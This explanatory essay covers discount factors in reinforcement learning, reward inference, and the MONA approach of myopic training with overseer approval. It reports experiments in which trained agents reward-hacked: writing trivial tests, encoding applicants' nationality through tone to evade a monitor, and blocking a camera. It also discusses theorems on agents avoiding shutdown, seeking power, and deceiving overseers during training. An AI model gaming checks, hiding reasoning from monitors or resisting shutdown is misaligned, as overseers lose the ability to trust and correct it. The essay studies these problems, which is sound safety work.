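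The same paper therefore also trains reward models to maximise a smoothed version of the score. On the landing task, the resulting agents hit the pad 70% of the time, compared with 50% under the usual training method and 100% under the task's standard reward function. The difference between 70% and 50% could be chance. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, rewards learned from comparisons of lap times gave an average lap of 270.7 seconds, compared with 277.7 under the usual method and 276.0 under the default reward.

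Participants in these two studies adjusted only the rewards, so it remains unclear whether the score would help anyone choose γ. As the 2026 paper presents it, the usual method of learning from human comparisons infers rewards under one γ and uses them under another. It adds up the predicted rewards in each clip without discounting, but the agent then maximises a discounted sum of those rewards. At γ = 0.99, the last reward in a 50-step clip should count for only 61% as much as the first, but the method weights them equally when it infers them.

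### Inferring a reward under the wrong γ

In inverse reinforcement learning, an observer watches someone act and infers which rewards would explain the behaviour, which requires assuming a discount factor. In Knox's two loops, the left one gives 1 and then 0, and the right one gives 0 and then x. If a person always goes left, an observer who assumes γ = 0.9 concludes that x is at most 1/0.9, or about 1.11. But if the person's γ is 0.4, x could be as high as 2.5. If x is 2, an agent that uses the observer's estimate at γ = 0.9 goes left forever and collects half the reward it could get by going right.

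An error in γ from 0.4 to 0.9 is large, but Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that even an arbitrarily small error in γ does not guarantee a small error in the reward.

Suppose a person can either do nothing or invest, giving up 1,000 now to receive b on the next step. An observer knows about the 1,000 and can tell from how often the person invests that investing is worth 1 more than doing nothing. The person's discount factor γ is 0.9, so 0.9b − 1,000 = 1, and b is about 1,112.2. The observer assumes γ is 0.901 and infers that b is 1,001/0.901, or about 1,111.0. At the person's real γ, that b makes investing worth 0.9 × 1,111.0 − 1,000, or about −0.1, so the optimal choice under the inferred reward is to do nothing.

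An error of 0.001 reverses the choice because two large amounts nearly cancel. If the observer's γ is too high by δ, the choice reverses whenever the amount given up exceeds γ/δ, which is 900 here. Halving the error only doubles this threshold.

The general proof relies on a change to the rewards called potential shaping, which assigns each state s any number Φ(s) and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. In the discounted sum, each term cancels against the next, leaving only −Φ of the starting state. This affects every policy equally, so someone who discounts by γ behaves the same with or without the change. But for an observer who assumes γ′, an extra reward of (γ − γ′)Φ(s′) remains at every step. Because Φ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh the real rewards even if γ and γ′ are almost equal.

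Skalse and Abate's theorem applies to any model of behaviour that potential shaping leaves unchanged. This includes the three standard ones, in which people act optimally, choose better actions more often, or act as randomly as their rewards allow. The theorem requires only that the choice of action affects what happens next in some state. Then, if the observer's γ differs at all from the person's, the inferred reward may have different optimal policies from the true one, whichever γ is used to compare them. The inferred reward isn't guaranteed to be even approximately right. If the distance between rewards is measured from 0 to 1, no guarantee below 0.5 is possible, and rewards 0.5 apart are nearly unrelated.

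This result describes the worst case. If the observer knows that no amount in the investment example exceeds 100, an error in γ below 0.009 can't reverse the choice. Skalse and Abate also cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which a more accurate model of behaviour reduced the error in the inferred reward. A wrong γ also matters less if the observer only wants to copy the person. An agent that uses the inferred reward with the same wrong γ, in the same environment, still behaves like the person, because the observer chose the reward to reproduce that behaviour.

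Any γ assumed for real people is certain to be somewhat wrong. Pitis notes that nobody has established a fixed discount as a model of human preferences, and *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* reports that measured preferences in humans and animals don't fit a fixed discount. A common alternative gives a reward t steps away a weight of 1/(1 + t). Someone with these weights appears to have a γ of 0.5 when choosing between a reward now and one a step later, but about 0.91 when choosing between rewards nine and ten steps away.

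An observer can try to measure the discount factor along with the reward, for instance with Bowling and colleagues' coin-flip comparisons. But the reward remains uncertain even when γ is right, because potential shaping changes the reward without changing behaviour. Skalse and Abate prove that a reward inferred correctly at one discount factor may lead to the wrong behaviour at another. An engineer who learns a reward from somewhat impatient people therefore can't count on improving the agent's behaviour by raising γ afterwards.

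## Choosing a short or long horizon for safety

A high discount factor suits a correct reward function because it can make worthwhile plans optimal even when they take a long time. But if the reward function contains an error, it can also make long plans for exploiting that error optimal.

Suppose an agent runs a machine and gets a reward of 1 for every item that a counter records. The machine makes one item per step, and the agent can choose between three plans:

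- Run the machine as it is.
- Service it for 10 steps without making anything, after which it makes 1.2 items per step.
- Rewire the counter for 50 steps without making anything, after which the counter records 2 items per step and the machine makes none.

The discounted values are 1/(1−γ), 1.2γ^10/(1−γ) and 2γ^50/(1−γ), so the optimal plan switches twice as γ rises.

| γ | Optimal plan | Items recorded per step | Items made per step |
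|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.982 | Run as it is | 1 | 1 |
| 0.982 to 0.987 | Service | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Above 0.987 | Rewire the counter | 2 | 0 |

With an accurate counter, servicing would be optimal at every γ above 0.982 and under both average reward and Blackwell optimality. With the faulty counter, rewiring is optimal under both criteria, and would be even if it took a million steps and raised the recorded rate only from 1.2 to 1.21. The designer can't spot the problem from the recorded reward, because it rises at both switches. The positive circuits that trainers create by praising too much are another error that far-sighted agents exploit and short-sighted ones often don't.

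A low γ is an unreliable safeguard, though. It helps here only because rewiring takes longer than servicing. If rewiring took 5 steps, it would beat servicing at every γ. A large enough reward also matters even from well beyond the effective horizon. If the rewired counter recorded a million items per step, rewiring would be optimal at any γ above about 0.76. A low γ can even encourage an exploit whose penalty comes late, as it led the self-driving car to accept a later collision for a small immediate reward.

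### Getting foresight from an overseer

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose keeping the agent short-sighted and letting an overseer supply the foresight. The name stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. In each state the agent chooses the action with the highest

immediate reward + approval,

where the approval is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards don't count, so this is discounting with γ = 0. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule or another model.

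In the machine example, an overseer who understands maintenance might give an approval of 1.5 for each step of servicing. Running the machine earns only 1 per step, so the agent services it. A step of rewiring earns nothing from the counter, and nothing from an overseer who sees no use in it. The overseer doesn't have to recognise that rewiring is harmful, whereas a designer who wanted to penalise it would have to.

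Reward hacking means getting a high reward through behaviour that the designer would not want. Farquhar and colleagues call it multi-step if it needs at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. They prove that a MONA agent choosing an action has an incentive to control the state, reward and approval of that step but not of later steps, whereas an ordinary agent has an incentive to control all of them. The MONA agent can still gain by misleading the overseer about the current step, so the method does not prevent single-step hacks.

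The MONA paper also proves that if the approval equals the best value obtainable from the next state, the MONA agent is optimal for the original reward function. If the approval equals the value of following an expert's policy from the next state, the agent does at least as well as the expert. These guarantees concern the recorded reward, so with the faulty counter, an approval based on the best obtainable value would lead the agent back to rewiring. MONA is therefore safe only if the overseer judges plans by something better than the recorded reward.

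### Three tests against ordinary reinforcement learning

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods used the same rewards for each step and differed only in whether later rewards counted towards earlier actions.

In the first setting, the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote ten tests for a programming problem and then a program. Another model rated whether each test was valid and correct, but not whether the tests covered the problem. The reward for the program was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character. (The researchers told the model to be a bad programmer, so that training had something to improve.)

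After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent typically repeated one trivial test ten times. On a problem about sorting a list, it tested only a list that was already sorted, and its program returned the input unchanged. Leaving out the sorting command made the program eight characters shorter, which raised its reward by 0.016. The MONA agent's program sorted the list. Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training gave higher recorded rewards on average, but MONA's programs did better on hidden tests.

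MONA did not reward the agent for varied tests either. It only removed the incentive to write trivial ones, so the good result probably came partly from how the model already wrote tests.

In the second setting, the same model handled invented loan applications. The rewarded decision always matched the applicant's nationality, but matched whether income exceeded expenses only 70% of the time. The agent first wrote a summary, and a monitor penalised any reference to nationality in it. The agent then decided from the summary alone, earning 1 if its decision matched the rewarded one and −1 otherwise. An agent that ignores nationality can earn at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average.

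MONA reached roughly 0.4. The ordinary agent exceeded that, although its monitor penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale up to 1. It had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary, for instance by describing the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. When the researchers changed only the stated nationality, the ordinary agent's score fell sharply and MONA's did not.

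The monitor may not be why the agent hid its reasoning. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally rewarded references to nationality, yet the agent still conveyed nationality only through tone. They think the model already avoided mentioning nationality before this training.

The third setting, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a four-by-four grid. The agent should push one box into a hole, after which a camera ends the episode. If the agent first blocks the camera with a box, it can push in two. It earns 1 per box and loses 0.01 per step, for at most 50 steps. The second box adds 1, while even 50 extra steps would subtract only 0.5, so an agent that plans the whole episode and has time to finish always gains by blocking the camera.

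Agents that looked one step ahead and had accurate approval pushed in one box, while agents with long horizons blocked the camera. With noisy approval, agents needed a longer horizon to do the task well, but within a range of horizons they still did it without blocking the camera. Making the camera harder to block extended this safe range to longer horizons, just as a longer rewiring job would allow a higher γ in the machine example. MONA could also remove the exploit from an agent that had already learned it.

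The approval in this game came from solving it with the correct rewards. An overseer could not do that for a task too complex to understand, so the game is better evidence about the effect of the horizon than about how reliable an overseer's approval would be.

### Approval is the hard part

Some natural ways to produce approval bring the problem back. In a variant of the loan task, the approval for a summary was the reward that a fixed copy of the model earned when it used the summary to make its decision. The agent again learned to convey nationality through tone, because this influenced the copy's decisions. Farquhar and colleagues therefore advise basing approval on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on how it turns out. If the overseer calculates approval from the full observed outcome, MONA becomes ordinary reinforcement learning.

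The follow-up *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) tried learned approval in the grid game. Approval was one classifier's estimated probability of the intended behaviour minus another's estimated probability of the exploit.

| Training | Exploit | Intended behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with exact approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

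The first two rows use data released by the original team, so they are not an independent replication. The third row is weak evidence of safety because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and it rarely completes anything, which leaves it little opportunity to exploit anything. The second classifier also had to learn to recognize the exploit, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

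Even with good approval, the agent won't learn excellent plans that the overseer can't appreciate. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of "Move 37", which the program AlphaGo played against the Go champion Lee Sedol. Top players first took it for a blunder and later called it brilliant, so an overseer would hardly have approved it in advance. In 2025 the researchers advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, and thought people could still catch those systems' mistakes by monitoring them.

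A compromise is to count rewards over the next M steps and use approval for everything after that. Unlike a discount, this cut-off ignores all later rewards, however large. In the machine example, a cut-off of 49 steps would rule out rewiring even if it yielded a million items per step. But a slightly longer horizon can lower even the recorded reward. In an example from Farquhar and colleagues, an agent that looks one step ahead earns a total of 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

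The size of a step matters too. If one step is a whole program, the agent can complete an exploit within a single step. In the programming task, for instance, it could write code that recognises the test inputs and returns the expected answers.

### Horizon and keeping options open

A long horizon can also give an agent a reason to avoid shutdown, even if its reward function doesn't refer to shutdown. Suppose an agent can either accept shutdown, which leaves it in one state forever, or walk down a corridor of 20 states to a hall from which it can settle in any of 99 other states. Each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1.

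Avoiding shutdown is optimal if the discounted average of the rewards on the other route exceeds the reward for shutdown. The corridor's rewards average 1/2, and the best of the 99 final states averages 0.99. The probability that avoiding shutdown is optimal is therefore

(1 − γ^20)/2 + 0.99γ^20.

| Criterion | Share of reward functions for which avoiding shutdown is optimal |
|---|---|
| γ = 0 | 50% |
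| γ = 0.9 | 56% |
| γ = 0.99 | 90% |
| γ = 0.999 | 98% |
| Average reward | 99% |

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proves more general results of this kind without assuming that rewards are random. It takes any reward function and considers every way of reassigning its rewards to the states. One action "tends to be optimal" over another if at least as many reassignments favour it as favour the other.

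One theorem holds for every γ. Roughly, an action tends to be optimal if the options that follow it include a copy of those that follow another action. The copy must match step by step, so the theorem doesn't cover the corridor example, where reaching any final state takes longer than shutting down.

Under average reward, only the states where the agent ends up have to match, because the journey has no effect on the average, even if the corridor is a million steps long. Average-optimal policies therefore tend not to settle in any one state, so they tend to avoid a shutdown state, which the agent can't leave. Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal policies at γ close to 1 also tend to accumulate resources.

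The power of a state can be defined as the average, over many reward functions, of the best value an agent can get from there on, leaving out the current reward and rescaling for γ. One action seeks more power than another if it leads, on average, to states with more power. Which action seeks more power can depend on γ. In an example from *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (Turner, 2022), one move seeks more power when γ is near 0 because it leads to more immediate choices, but a different move seeks more power when γ is near 1.

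Turner proves that at γ = 1, if an agent can stay where it is, staying is a maximally power-seeking action under this definition. Every state the agent could reach by moving now is still reachable a step later, so no move can be expected to increase its power. The delay carries no penalty, just as under the average-reward criterion. Most reward functions still require the agent to move eventually, since average-optimal policies tend not to stay in one place for ever.

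These theorems apply less directly to trained systems than their titles may suggest. They cover optimal policies in finite MDPs where the agent can see the state, while trained systems are rarely optimal and usually see only part of their situation. Turner's thesis extends the results to many other ways of making decisions, which weakens the objection that trained systems are rarely optimal.

Counting all reassignments equally is another limitation, because designers don't assign rewards at random. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some reward functions are more likely than others, but argue that a designer may still find it hard to specify one without this kind of bad incentive.

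Seeking power is also not always optimal. In one of their examples with random rewards, a move leads to a state with power 3/4 instead of 2/3 but is optimal for only a third of reward functions, because for the rest it is a detour.

### The case for short-sighted agents, and the objections

Deceiving an overseer often means giving something up now to get more later. An AI system might, for example, behave well in training so that people deploy it, and then pursue other goals. A system that never gives up anything now for a later gain would seem to have no reason to deceive in this way. The forum essay *Open Problems with Myopia* sets out this argument and several ways it can fail.

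The most basic objection is that short-sighted training does not necessarily produce a short-sighted system. Setting γ = 0 determines which actions training reinforces, but systems with very different goals could take the same actions during training. Farquhar and colleagues observe that language models trained to predict one token at a time still write coherent paragraphs. They also warn that a model with a stable character might carry out long exploits that its training never encouraged.

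A system that cares only about the present may still act as if it cared about the future. In the essay's example, pressing a button gives an agent a reward of 1 now but takes 10 from the agent in the next episode. A short-sighted agent should press it, and refraining stands for deception. But suppose the agent believes that its predecessor reasoned exactly as it does. If it presses, its predecessor presumably pressed too, so it expects 1 − 10 = −9. If it refrains, it expects 0, so it refrains for its own immediate benefit.

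An agent's uncertainty about the time can have the same effect. If pressing subtracts 10 from the reward of every agent after step 1,000, an agent that assigns more than a 10% probability to being one of them won't press. A system that can't tell training from deployment might reason similarly. The essay suggests designing agents that ignore such considerations, but one commenter expects this to be about as hard as aligning them.

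The agent's goal matters as well as its horizon. An agent whose only goal is not to press the button is perfectly short-sighted and never presses it. More realistically, an agent that wants approval for its current action may try to manipulate whoever gives that approval.

Hiding information from the overseer limits such manipulation but makes the agent less useful. The essay adapts an example from the researcher Richard Ngo in which an agent plans a novel full of propaganda for AI. An overseer who reads the propaganda may come to believe it and approve the plan, but one who doesn't read it can't judge what the novel would lead to. If overseers reject whatever they can't judge, the agent can do only things whose benefits are immediate and easy to explain. That rules out many useful tasks, such as servicing a machine before it fails.
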